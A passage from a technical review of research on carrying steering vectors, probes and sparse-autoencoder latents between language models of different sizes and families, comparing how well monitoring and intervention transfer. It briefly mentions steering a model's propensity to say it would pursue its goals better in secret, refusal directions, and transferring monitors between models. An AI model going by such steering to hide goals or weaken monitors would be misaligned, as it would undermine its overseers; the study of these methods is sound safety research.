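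Bello and colleagues' main numerical test uses questions with two possible answers. One question asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret. The model's propensity is the score it gives the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the score it gives the other answer. They steered the 9B model with its own vector, then with the 2B model's vector, and compared the propensities question by question. On most tasks, the correlation was high and the mean squared difference was low.

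These two measures can look good even when the carried vector is weak. Suppose the unsteered propensities on four questions are −4, −1, 2 and 5. The native vector adds 2 to each and the carried vector adds 0.2. The correlation between the two sets of results is exactly 1, although the carried vector has a tenth of the effect. The mean squared difference is 3.24, which means little unless we know how far the native vector moved the answers. If it barely moved them, a carried vector that did nothing would give a low mean squared difference.

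Their formula for carrying a vector also includes the map's constant offset, which should cancel. Keeping it adds the same unrelated vector to every direction they carry. Chen and colleagues leave it out.

Bello and colleagues propose that directions transfer because models trained on similar data share one set of features, and each model holds a linear projection of it. They tested this by using linear regression to predict the 16,384 decoder directions of a 2B model's SAE from those of a 9B model's SAE. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But they paired the latents by index number, which is arbitrary in separately trained SAEs. If every decoder direction has length 1, as is common, the directions have a total norm of 128, and regression on 3,584 unrelated predictors would reduce the error to about 113 by chance. The test therefore gives no real support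 to the explanation, though the steering results don't depend on it. The study also reports that refusal-related directions carried over between the two models.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a map between two models without running either on any text. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the dot product of this vector with the final activation gives the token's score. Models that share a tokenizer each have an unembedding vector for the same token, so Lee and colleagues used least squares on 100,000 tokens to fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the middle of the first model.

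Vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and a preference for short-term rewards, were transferred from the 1B and 3B Llama-3 models to the 8B model. In most cases, the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour rose and fell with steering strength much as it did under the 8B model's own vector. Toxicity vectors were also transferred between four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Transferred vectors usually gave toxicity scores similar to those from the model's own vectors.

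Surprisingly, a map between output vectors works in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that adding a token's unembedding vector to the final activation raises that token's score, and that the residual stream passes earlier additions on to the end. The transferred vectors seem to keep their meaning. For example, the vector for short-term rewards, moved from the 8B model to the 3B model, lay closest to tokens such as "simpler" and "immediate".

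This method's success is also surprising because a map fitted on unembedding vectors, which score activations the way probes do, follows the rule for carrying probes. That rule suits steering vectors only if the models differ by a rotation. The method's success therefore suggests that the GPT-2 and Llama models are related by something close to a rotation, at least in the directions these vectors use. Within both families, the angles between tokens' unembedding vectors were also similar across most model sizes, as a rotation would require. The angles agreed poorly among the Gemma-2 models, which were left out of the steering tests.

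Affine maps have not always worked as well. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had mixed or negative results with them and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder instead. Oozeer and colleagues also trained their maps on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors. One possible explanation for their results is that such narrow data doesn't vary enough to determine a good linear map, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

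### Some languages transfer and others do not

Chen and colleagues used their stitching maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to change the language in which a model answers. They took 100 paired sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings and subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on tokens in another language. After scaling this vector $v$ to length 1, they steered with

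$$h' = h + (\bar z - v^{\top}h)\,v,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average value of $v^{\top}h$ on text in the other language. The edit sets the activation's component along $v$ to a typical value for that language and changes nothing else. To carry the vector, they mapped it, rescaled it to length 1 and measured $\bar z$ again in the target. The direction therefore comes from the source model, but the size of the edit comes from the target, which avoids the problem of differing scales at the cost of needing some text in each language.

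Chen and colleagues tested the vectors on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. On average, the transferred vectors got the models to answer in the target language. The researchers divided each transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's and capped the ratio at 1. The ratios clustered around 0 and 1, meaning that some languages transferred almost completely and others hardly at all, so the average describes few of them well.

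Language directions transferred better for more common languages. One explanation is that the maps were fitted on general web text, where a rare language contributes little to the error that fitting minimises. Another is that the smaller model represents rare languages poorly. Directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results than the language directions.

### A reasoning direction in much larger models

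*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) transfers a vector across a far greater difference in size, from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often check work that is already correct. The vector is meant to reduce this checking.

Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on the activations of one layer. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in one solved competition problem where the model was about to express doubt, for example with "Wait". At each point the description $e_i$ ended with a prediction of what would come next. He replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, giving $e_i'$. With $R$ as the second model, the vector is

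$$N \propto \sum_{i=1}^{35} \frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|}, \qquad \delta_i = R(e_i') - R(e_i),$$

scaled to length 1. During reasoning, he replaced the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha\|h\|N$ at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

For each larger model, he fitted a ridge regression on shared text, used it to map $N$ into that model, and rescaled the result. He then tested the rescaled vector on 400 questions from a standard mathematics benchmark and on 128 harder competition problems.

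| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Tokens saved, 400 questions | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved, hard problems | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The vector clearly works in all the larger models, but their savings are similar partly because of tuning. Vitenko chose each model's strength using separate questions. He considered only strengths that lowered accuracy on those questions by at most one point and didn't make too many answers reach the length limit, then picked the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The margin for error in choosing a strength can also be small. The vector worked in the 235B model at a strength of 1.5, but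 at 2 the model reached the length limit in 39% of its attempts, often because it was repeating itself.

Steering reduced accuracy on hard problems most in the source model, so the transfer did not cause the loss. The larger models solved at least 97.8% of the 400 easier questions without steering, so those questions are a weak test of whether steering harmed their reasoning.

Random vectors sent through the same maps lengthened answers by 3.5 to 7.2%, so the savings come from the direction of the edit, not its size. Vitenko also built a standard mean-difference vector by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" paragraphs from the average before ordinary ones. On the 400 questions, this vector saved 26.7% of tokens when built directly in the 8B model and 22.0%, about 82% as much, when built in the 1.7B model and carried over.

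The transferred $N$ saved 31.9%, more than the 8B model's own mean difference. But $N$ also saved more than the mean difference in the 1.7B model, so this result doesn't mean that transfer improves a vector. A proper native baseline for $N$ would require training a natural language autoencoder on the 8B model, which transferring $N$ was meant to avoid.

### Reading the larger models with the same maps

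Vitenko also tried to use the 1.7B model's autoencoder to read the larger models' activations. He mapped the activations into the 1.7B model's space, had the autoencoder describe them in text and reconstruct them from the description, and mapped the result back. This preserved 33% of the variance for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations. The maps alone, without the text step, preserved 58% and 69%, so most of the extra loss came from the descriptions.

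The more interesting test was whether a description contains anything specific to the larger model. At about 964 paragraph breaks per model, the 1.7B model and a larger model were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the descriptions reflect the model and not just the text, they should differ in the same direction as the models. They did so only slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how doubt was scored.

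In this experiment, a vector carried through the maps steered the larger models well, but the same maps revealed very little of what was specific to those models. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis about monitoring and intervention predicts, although the two tasks weren't equally hard. The reading test required a free-text description, which is much more demanding than a yes-or-no probe, and it removed everything the two models had in common. But a monitor is meant to detect what the target model is about to do. If a transferred monitor only describes the text, running the small model on the same text would work as well.

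### Matching directions by their effect

The maps so far pair activations, or unembedding vectors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow instead pair directions that have the same effect on the output. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final activation when a number at an earlier layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Write $h_p$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $z_q$ for the final activation at position $q$. They add up the Jacobians for every $q$ from $p$ to the end of the text, then average over many texts and positions:

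$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \sum_{q=p}^{n} \frac{\partial z_q}{\partial h_p} \Big\rangle, \qquad v_t = J_\ell^{\top}u_t.$$

The angle brackets denote the average, $n$ is the last position in the text, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of word $t$. The vector $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce $t$. Every model has such a vector for "dog", regardless of its axes or width, so two models' vectors for the same word can be paired to fit a map between them.

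Matching by effect could succeed where matching by activation fails, because a map between activations is fitted to whatever varies most. Suppose one coordinate of the target's activation has 100 times the variance of a second, but the later layers use only the second. A map that predicts the first coordinate perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance but is useless for steering. In this example, the first coordinate of every $v_t$ is zero because changing it doesn't affect the output, so a map fitted on these vectors must get the second coordinate right.

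Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, such as Llama, Qwen and Pythia, then steered with 300 other words. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, with much less effect on "carburetor", so they recorded the shifts in 2,499 other words. They compared the pattern of shifts under the vector carried over from the other model with the pattern under the target model's own vector. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map gave 0.85 and 0.78, and rotations fitted on shuffled words gave zero or less.

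This test is stricter than checking whether the intended word became more likely, because it also compares side effects. In text, maps fitted on activations did at least as well as matching by effect, with a correlation of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map. A linear map between unembedding vectors alone, which is close to Lee and colleagues' method, gave 0.68 in middle and late layers, but only 0.44 to 0.48 between 20% and 33% of the way through the model, where the Jacobian vectors gave about 0.85. A map based on the output vocabulary probably becomes less reliable the further it is from the output.

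Jacobian vectors do transfer better than activation vectors when the two models process different kinds of input. Qwen3-VL answers questions about images, and the geometry of its activations for image patches had no detectable similarity to that of a language model's activations. The geometry of the two models' Jacobian vectors was still detectably similar, because these vectors describe effects on words in both models. With maps fitted on the same 512 words, transferred Jacobian vectors changed the object that Qwen3-VL reported in 80% of tests, compared with 41% for activation vectors.

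The method has limits that matter for safety work. It averages over contexts and uses only the first-order effect of small changes. The main tests also cover single words, but flattery or caution can't be defined by a single word's score.

### A failed transfer between close relatives

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found that steering directions barely transferred between two 7B models with the same width and depth. The source was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, and the target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. The researchers had language models label each sentence of the source's reasoning for six behaviours, including changing strategy, expressing uncertainty and checking a result. For each behaviour, they used ridge regression to find a direction in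 layer 13 of the source, then moved it to the target with a nearest-neighbour mapping between paired tokens.

They steered the target model along four of the directions at nine strengths and looked for a dose-response, an effect that grows steadily with steering strength. They found none in accuracy, reasoning length or how often the behaviours occurred.

The directions worked no better for monitoring than for steering. Gjølbye and colleagues correlated each direction with how often the target model showed the corresponding behaviour, and the absolute correlation was below 0.04 for four of the six. The highest correlation was 0.16, for the direction for dividing a problem into subgoals, but that direction correlated almost as strongly with the problem's difficulty.

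The paper concludes that behaviour directions from one model can't be used to steer another, but its design is too limited to support such a general conclusion. The directions are regression weights, which suit detection but are often poor for steering, even in the model they come from. The transfer test doesn't include a baseline for steering a model with its own directions, so it can't separate a failure to transfer from a failure to steer at all. A related experiment suggests that the baseline effect would have been small. When Gjølbye and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along its own direction for problem difficulty, the effects were indistinguishable from those of random directions.

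### What explains the disagreement?

The experiments differ in so many respects that no single cause stands out from the results alone.

| Study | Models | Carried vector | Map fitted on | Result against native steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | Mean differences | Activations | Similar answers question by question |
| Lee and colleagues | Within Llama-3 and within GPT-2 | Behaviour and toxicity vectors | Unembedding vectors | Similar trends in most cases |
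| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Mean differences for languages | Activations | Near 0 for some languages, near 1 for others |
| Vitenko | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Mean difference for doubt | Activations | About 82% of the native saving |
| Murphy and Brostow | Five language-model families | Jacobian vectors for words | Jacobian vectors | Side effects correlate at 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Regression weights for behaviours | Paired tokens | No dose-response; no native baseline |

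Model family is a poor explanation for why some steering directions transfer and others don't. The clearest failure involved two closely related models, while word directions transferred across five families. A shared family makes transfer easier, because a shared tokenizer lets researchers pair tokens directly, but it doesn't guarantee transfer and may not be necessary for it.

There is better evidence that the concept matters. Chen and colleagues changed only the language, keeping the models, layers and method fixed, and the results ranged from complete failure to full success. How researchers build the vector matters too. Vitenko transferred two vectors into the 8B model through the same map, both meant to reduce doubt. The edited-description vector cut token use by 31.9%, and the mean-difference vector cut it by 22.0%.

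The choice of layer seems to matter less, within limits. When Vitenko tried layers 18 to 30 of the 36-layer 8B model, layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, and only layer 18 was too weak. The failure between the two 7B models could be partly due to the map, which used a nearest-neighbour method instead of the regressions that worked elsewhere. Steering the source model with those behaviour directions first, then transferring them with an ordinary ridge map, would separate the possible causes.

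### Win rates and effect sizes

A win rate can't establish that steering directions lose nothing when transferred to another model, even if, for example, a study found a win rate of 72% for transferred directions and 69% for native ones, with no significant difference between them.

A win rate is the share of comparisons that the steered output wins, for example by showing more of a trait than the unsteered answer to the same prompt. It doesn't measure the size of each win. A vector that makes every review slightly happier has a win rate of 100%, while one that makes 70% of reviews far happier and the rest slightly sadder has a win rate of only 70%, even though its average effect is much larger.

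Murphy and Brostow carried word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never seen text, and classifier vectors into language models. The average effect had the right sign for all 437 pairs in both directions, but the carried vectors had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. In the image classifiers, a carried vector raised the target class's score by 3.1 units on a log-odds scale, compared with 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. In the language models, the figures were 3.1 and 15.7.

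Choosing the best strength for each vector can also hide a difference in precision. Suppose the native vector points exactly along sentiment, and the carried one is 60 degrees away from it. At equal length, the carried vector changes sentiment half as much. Doubling its length makes up the difference, and the two vectors could then have the same win rate. But the carried vector also moves the activation 1.73 units in unrelated directions for every unit of sentiment, while the native vector moves it none. A comparison at the best strength would not show that the carried vector is much less precise unless the unrelated change made the answers worse.

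In the image experiments, which transfer method worked better depended on how the steering strength was chosen. At one fixed strength, vectors transferred by an unrestricted linear map changed the object that Qwen3-VL reported in 85% of tests, compared with 72% for vectors transferred by a rotation. When each method used its best strength, the rotation reached 87% and the linear map 84%.

A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two vectors are equally effective. With 100 independent prompts for each vector, a 3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. To claim equality, researchers need to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then show that the plausible range excludes anything worse. Vitenko did this for accuracy with a 2-point limit, which no vector met on the hard problems.

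A test of precision would compare the carried and native vectors at equal side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker do. Vitenko's test of mean-difference vectors comes fairly close, because he reports both the tokens saved and the accuracy lost. On the hard problems, the 8B model's own vector saved 8.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while the vector carried over from the 1.7B model saved 8.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The maps between these models preserved only 58% of the variance on a round trip, so near-native steering didn't need a close match of the whole activation. This counts against the claim that intervention requires such a match, but output length is easy to change. Banning the words that introduce doubt, at the same paragraph breaks, saved 13.1% of tokens on those problems and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

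## Does precise control need a finer match?

Many different vectors could shorten a model's reasoning, so Vitenko's success with a rough map is weak evidence that such a map would also work for more exact edits. Removing a single latent wherever it is active leaves less room for error, as does replacing a model's whole activation with a translated one.

### Removing the same latent from two dictionaries

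*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match in a second SAE. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same layer of the same network and differed only in their random seed, so the test needed no alignment map. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each.

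Li pairs the latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between decoder directions. Removing a latent means subtracting its contribution, which is its activity times its decoder direction, from every activation in the layer. The later layers then run on what remains. Let $\delta$ be the resulting change in the encoder's final output, and $\delta'$ the change from removing the match instead. The output error is

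$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where both sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If removing the match changed the output in exactly the right direction but by half the right amount, the pair would just pass.

The table gives results for 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. A match is strong if the cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder directions is above 0.7 and so is the similarity between their encoder weights.

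| Layer and dictionary | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

No weaker match passed in these settings, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the latents. Similar weights were therefore necessary but often not enough.

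With 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed at layer 11 of DINOv2, compared with 12% at layer 6. DINOv2 has 12 layers, so an edit at layer 6 goes through six more layers and an edit at layer 11 through only one. The gap may come from these later layers, or it may arise because the layer 6 dictionaries matched less well to begin with. They had 512 strong matches, compared with 1,301 at layer 11. They were also the densest, with 552 latents active at an average token.

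### How close does the match have to be?

The two removals can be compared before any later layer runs. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the similarity between the latents' activities, and $r$ the size of the match's activity relative to the original's. Li shows that the mismatch at the edited layer, measured in the same way as $\epsilon$, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

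The best possible $r$ is $c\rho$, which leaves a mismatch of $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Keeping this below 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Suppose two latents are always active together in the same proportion, so $\rho = 1$, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7. They are interchangeable for monitoring, but as edits they differ by at least 0.51, about twice the limit, so this match is too coarse for intervention.

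Removal can also fail when the decoder directions match exactly. Li copied the SAEs, keeping every decoder direction in place but moving the encoders to other latents. Each pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, yet none of the 640 pairs passed, because the wrong encoder determined where and how much to subtract. Steering by adding the decoder direction at a fixed strength would have worked the same with these copies as with the originals, since it doesn't use the encoder. Removal therefore needs a closer match than steering does, and some pairs that failed this test could still steer alike.

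The failures come from the dictionaries, because the network is the same in both cases. Copying the original latent, with its encoder and decoder, would reproduce the edit exactly. For two different models, the result suggests that a latent's nearest counterpart in the target's own SAE may not produce the same edit. It doesn't test transferring the latent itself through an alignment map. The pass rates also depend on the limit Li chose. At layer 6, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.5.

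### Shared latents that steer and shared latents that don't

Ognev and colleagues tested interventions across different models, using the dictionary they had trained jointly on four of them. They chose 12 latents, ten for higher-level patterns and two for particular words. For each latent, they added the model's own decoder direction at every token while the model continued 16 prompts. The strength was a multiple of the latent's strongest natural activity. Language models then judged the continuations without being told which came from steered models.

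Steering at the natural strength raised the average rate at which the concept appeared by 16 to 22 percentage points and barely changed coherence in three of the models. Steering at twice that strength raised the rate by 30 to 42 points, but coherence in those three models fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 2.5. Gemma's text was judged incoherent even without steering. Random latents of the same size changed the rate by at most 4 points.

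At double strength, a latent for rock layers and one for text in capitals worked in all four models, and latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and the years in citations didn't work in any model at any strength.

Poor matching between the models probably doesn't explain those failures. Each model used a direction trained to reconstruct its own activations, so a mismatch should still have left the month latent working in at least one of them. Ognev and colleagues attribute the failures to Arad and colleagues' distinction between latents that detect a word and latents that produce one. If they are right, a finer match wouldn't help, because the latents have no control over the output to transfer.

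Joint training could also have damaged the directions in all four models. Steering each model with a month latent from its own separately trained SAE would test this. The closest available comparison is an automatic score for whether changing a latent has the effect its description predicts. It averaged 0.28 for shared latents and 0.32 to 0.41 for latents from separate SAEs. None of the differences was statistically significant, but only 4 to 10% of the separate latents had descriptions clear enough to be included, so the comparison could have missed a real loss.

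Shared latents also had only partly similar effects across models. For 280 latents, Ognev and colleagues amplified the latent in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This underestimates the agreement because the same concept can appear in different languages. For example, amplifying the rock-layer latent promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

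They also computed Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for the same latent in different models. The average correlation between models was 0.48 for output scores and 0.52 for input scores. By this measure, a latent's role in reading carried over only slightly better than its role in writing, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. However, the input score depends on the decoder direction as well as on what the latent detects, so a difference in decoders can lower the score even if both latents detect the same thing.

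### Predicting side effects in a new model

An exact edit also has to leave everything else alone. For a small edit of size $\alpha$ along a decoder direction $d$, the change in some later latent $j$ is roughly

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j^{\top} d,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of that latent's activity with respect to the edited activation. The gradients belong to the model's later layers, so a map fitted only to activations gives no guarantee about side effects.

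Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering a latent without steering it. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment added each latent's decoder direction at the last token and measured two properties. Stability is how consistently token scores change in the same direction across texts. Collateral is how many latents in a later layer change noticeably. The predictors included how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours', which other latents tend to be active with it, and how strongly it directly affects token scores.

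A regression on these predictors had some predictive power in every model. On latents left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for collateral. But the regression was refitted for each model, and the predictors that mattered varied between models. The best single predictor of collateral was crowding among decoder directions in GPT-2 and the direct effect on token scores in Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the size of the encoder weights and stability.

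Duan then used the predictions to choose latents expected to steer cleanly, and compared them on new texts with latents expected to steer badly. In GPT-2, the chosen latents were more stable and had less collateral for the same size of effect. In Pythia their only advantage was stability, and in Llama it was lower collateral, at 0.21 compared with 0.28. In Gemma the reduction in collateral was tiny.

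So a researcher who transfers latents to a new model can't assume that a rule for choosing clean ones will still work. Refitting the rule means steering a sample of latents in the target and measuring the effects, which is some of the work that transfer was supposed to save. The models' SAEs also had different designs, so the models themselves may not be the cause. When Duan kept Llama but quadrupled the size of its SAE dictionary, selection improved stability instead of collateral. The experiment also didn't match latents between models, so it doesn't show whether a particular latent keeps its side effects after transfer.

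### Running one model's activation in another

Steering adds a translated vector to an activation that the target computed itself. Replacing that activation with a translated one depends much more on the map's accuracy. Suppose an activation lies 100 units from the average, a steering vector is 10 units long, and the map loses 60% of the squared length of each. The error is then about 8 units in the steering vector but about 77 in the translated activation. A map that is accurate enough for steering could easily be too inaccurate for replacement.

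Kim and colleagues used the Universal Activation Bus to test replacement. They took the source model's last-token activation from halfway through its layers, translated it, and inserted it halfway through the target model's layers. The target's upper layers then predicted the next token. The Bus's training had never involved running a translated activation through a model.

The prediction matched the target's normal one 72 to 88% of the time, depending on the pair of models. That was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two unmodified models agreed. The upper layers also determined the style of the answer. When the researchers asked which AI model was answering, Llama's activation followed by Qwen's upper layers produced "I am Qwen". Qwen's activation followed by Llama's upper layers first denied being an AI model, as Llama does, and then called itself a language model.

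These figures probably overstate how well the translated activation can replace a real one, partly because the models had already passed a screen for linear alignment. The translated activation also replaced only the one at the last position, so the target's upper layers could still use its own activations for all the earlier text. A useful control would insert an activation from an unrelated text and measure how often the prediction still matched.

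Chen and colleagues' stitching test was harsher, because the larger Gemma model received translated activations for the whole text. Its next-token loss rose, which means the probability it gave the correct token fell by a typical factor of 2.5. Kim and colleagues also cite *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) as evidence that a receiving network may be unable to use a translated activation even when the geometry is similar.

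### How translation errors grow

A translated activation starts with some error $e_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The error also changes what each later layer adds to the residual stream. For small errors,

$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,e_\ell,$$

where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. If every layer lengthened the error by 5%, it would be 2.4 times as large after the 18 layers that remain in Qwen3-4B. If every layer shortened it by 5%, only 40% would be left. The outcome depends on the direction of the error as well as on its size.

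For an edit, the important question is whether the error grows more than the intended effect. Li found one pair of latents in DINOv2 whose removals differed by 0.178 at the edited layer, well within the limit, but by 0.451 at the output. These are squared quantities, so the network amplified the mismatch about 1.6 times as much as it amplified the edit. This happened within a single layer and the final normalisation, mostly before the normalisation. The pair behaved the same way on a fresh set of images, so chance in the choice of images doesn't explain the result.

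In each setting, the mismatch at the edited layer correctly predicted whether a pair would pass at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. There were 34 errors at layer 6, with six layers still to run. In these networks, when a pair failed at the output, the two edits usually already differed at the layer where they were made.

Errors can also have little effect on the output even when the map does nothing to reduce them. The later layers may barely respond to them, as probably happened with OLMo's reconstructions in the Bus. The top token may also lead by enough that an error doesn't change which token the model picks. If the best next token scores 4 points above the second best, an error that shifts the difference by 1 leaves the choice the same. With a lead of 0.5, the same error could change it.

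The share of matching tokens can therefore be high even when the underlying probabilities are wrong. Occasional mismatches also matter more in longer text. If each token had an independent 88% chance of matching, 20 tokens in a row would match only about 8% of the time.

### Translating only the final activation

A translation at the last layer has no later layers in which its errors could grow. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, run the source model and fit an affine map from its final activation to the target's. The target's output head, the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores, then determines the next token. The source runs on the extended text, and the process repeats.

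Some pairs wrote coherent text this way. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. This makes sense because a final activation mainly represents what comes next, so if the tokenizers split the next word differently, the two models are predicting different things at the same point. Language-model judges gave even good pairs only 60 to 70% of an ordinary model's score, and human raters gave them 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good unmodified models.

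On 100 multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 correctly by itself and 68 through the output head of Llama-3-8B. Llama answered 58 correctly by itself and 48 through Qwen's head (58 in a second experiment). A strong source model can do well through a weaker model's head because the source does nearly all the computation.

This is closer to monitoring than to intervention, even though it produces text. The output head is a linear readout with one score for every token in the vocabulary, and no further computation uses the translated activation. Gorbett and Jana also transferred much coarser classifiers between text-embedding models, such as one that sorts news articles into four topics, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that reading also needs a finer match when it has to make finer distinctions.

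Gorbett and Jana repeated the exam with maps between earlier layers, and accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through both models. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. That seems to conflict with the 72 to 88% that Kim and colleagues got at half depth, but the tests may not be comparable. Gorbett and Jana describe their evaluation as generation through the target's output head. If the translated activation skipped the target's upper layers, the target would probably have failed the exam even with a perfect map, because a middle-layer activation isn't yet in the form the head was trained on.

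The paper also reports that the middle-layer maps fitted their training pairs to machine precision. This probably means that the software solved the regression accurately, which doesn't show that the regression predicted well. Each output number had about 4,000 adjustable weights for 1.55 million pairs, too few to fit real activations that closely. The zero scores are therefore poor evidence that middle layers can't be matched.

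### Varying the match while keeping the edit fixed

The hypothesis is about how fine the match is, so a direct test would take several matches of different quality between the same two models and transfer one fixed edit and a probe through each. None of these experiments does this with both the edit and the probe.

Li comes closest to keeping the edit fixed. Besides the one-to-one match, the experiment tried to reproduce each removal with up to eight latents from the second SAE, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 304 pairs succeeded with the one-to-one match, 304 with up to eight latents, and 345 with the weighted sum. At layer 11 with the smaller dictionary, the counts were 1,790, 1,795 and 1,852. More flexible matches fixed few of the failures, which suggests that most of them weren't caused by one latent splitting into several. Resolution could still matter,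 because even the weighted sums rarely reproduced the removals that had failed.

Murphy and Brostow varied the map between different language models while steering with the same word vectors. Their unrestricted linear map reproduced the native side effects more faithfully than their rotation, but the rotation was already good, so the benefit of a finer match looks gradual. We would need probes carried through the same two maps to tell whether monitoring would have improved less.

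The Bus offers a practical way to run the full test. Kim and colleagues attached OLMo several times using different amounts of text, producing matches of different quality. A researcher could carry the same sentiment probe and steering vector through each version and compare them with OLMo's own probe and vector at equal side effect. If the hypothesis is right, the probe would stop improving early as the match got finer, while the steering vector would keep getting better. If they improved together, the difference between monitoring and intervention would have to come from something other than the resolution of the match.

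## When both are tested on the same models, does reading carry over better than steering?

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors between the same three models, at the same layers, using maps fitted on the same neutral text. A difference in models therefore can't explain a gap between reading and steering in their results, although it could in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

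Sadeghi and Becker tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, taking activations about 44% of the way through each model. For truthfulness, they used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with 5,882 true and false answers. They ran the probe on a question followed by an answer, and measured how much steering changes the log-probability of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The steering prompt is the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

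Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of steering as the shift in predictions on neutral text, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over 200 sentences. For each model and concept, they compared all steering vectors at the same small level of side effect, which was that of the model's own mean difference at a modest strength.

### Two peaks within one model

Before transferring any directions between models, Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions on the path from the covariance-corrected detector to the mean difference. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the position on this path, and they measured it in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension among texts of the same class. In all six combinations of model and concept, detection peaked near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering peaked between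 $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference.

Repeating this at ten depths gave 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference for truthfulness didn't steer at all.

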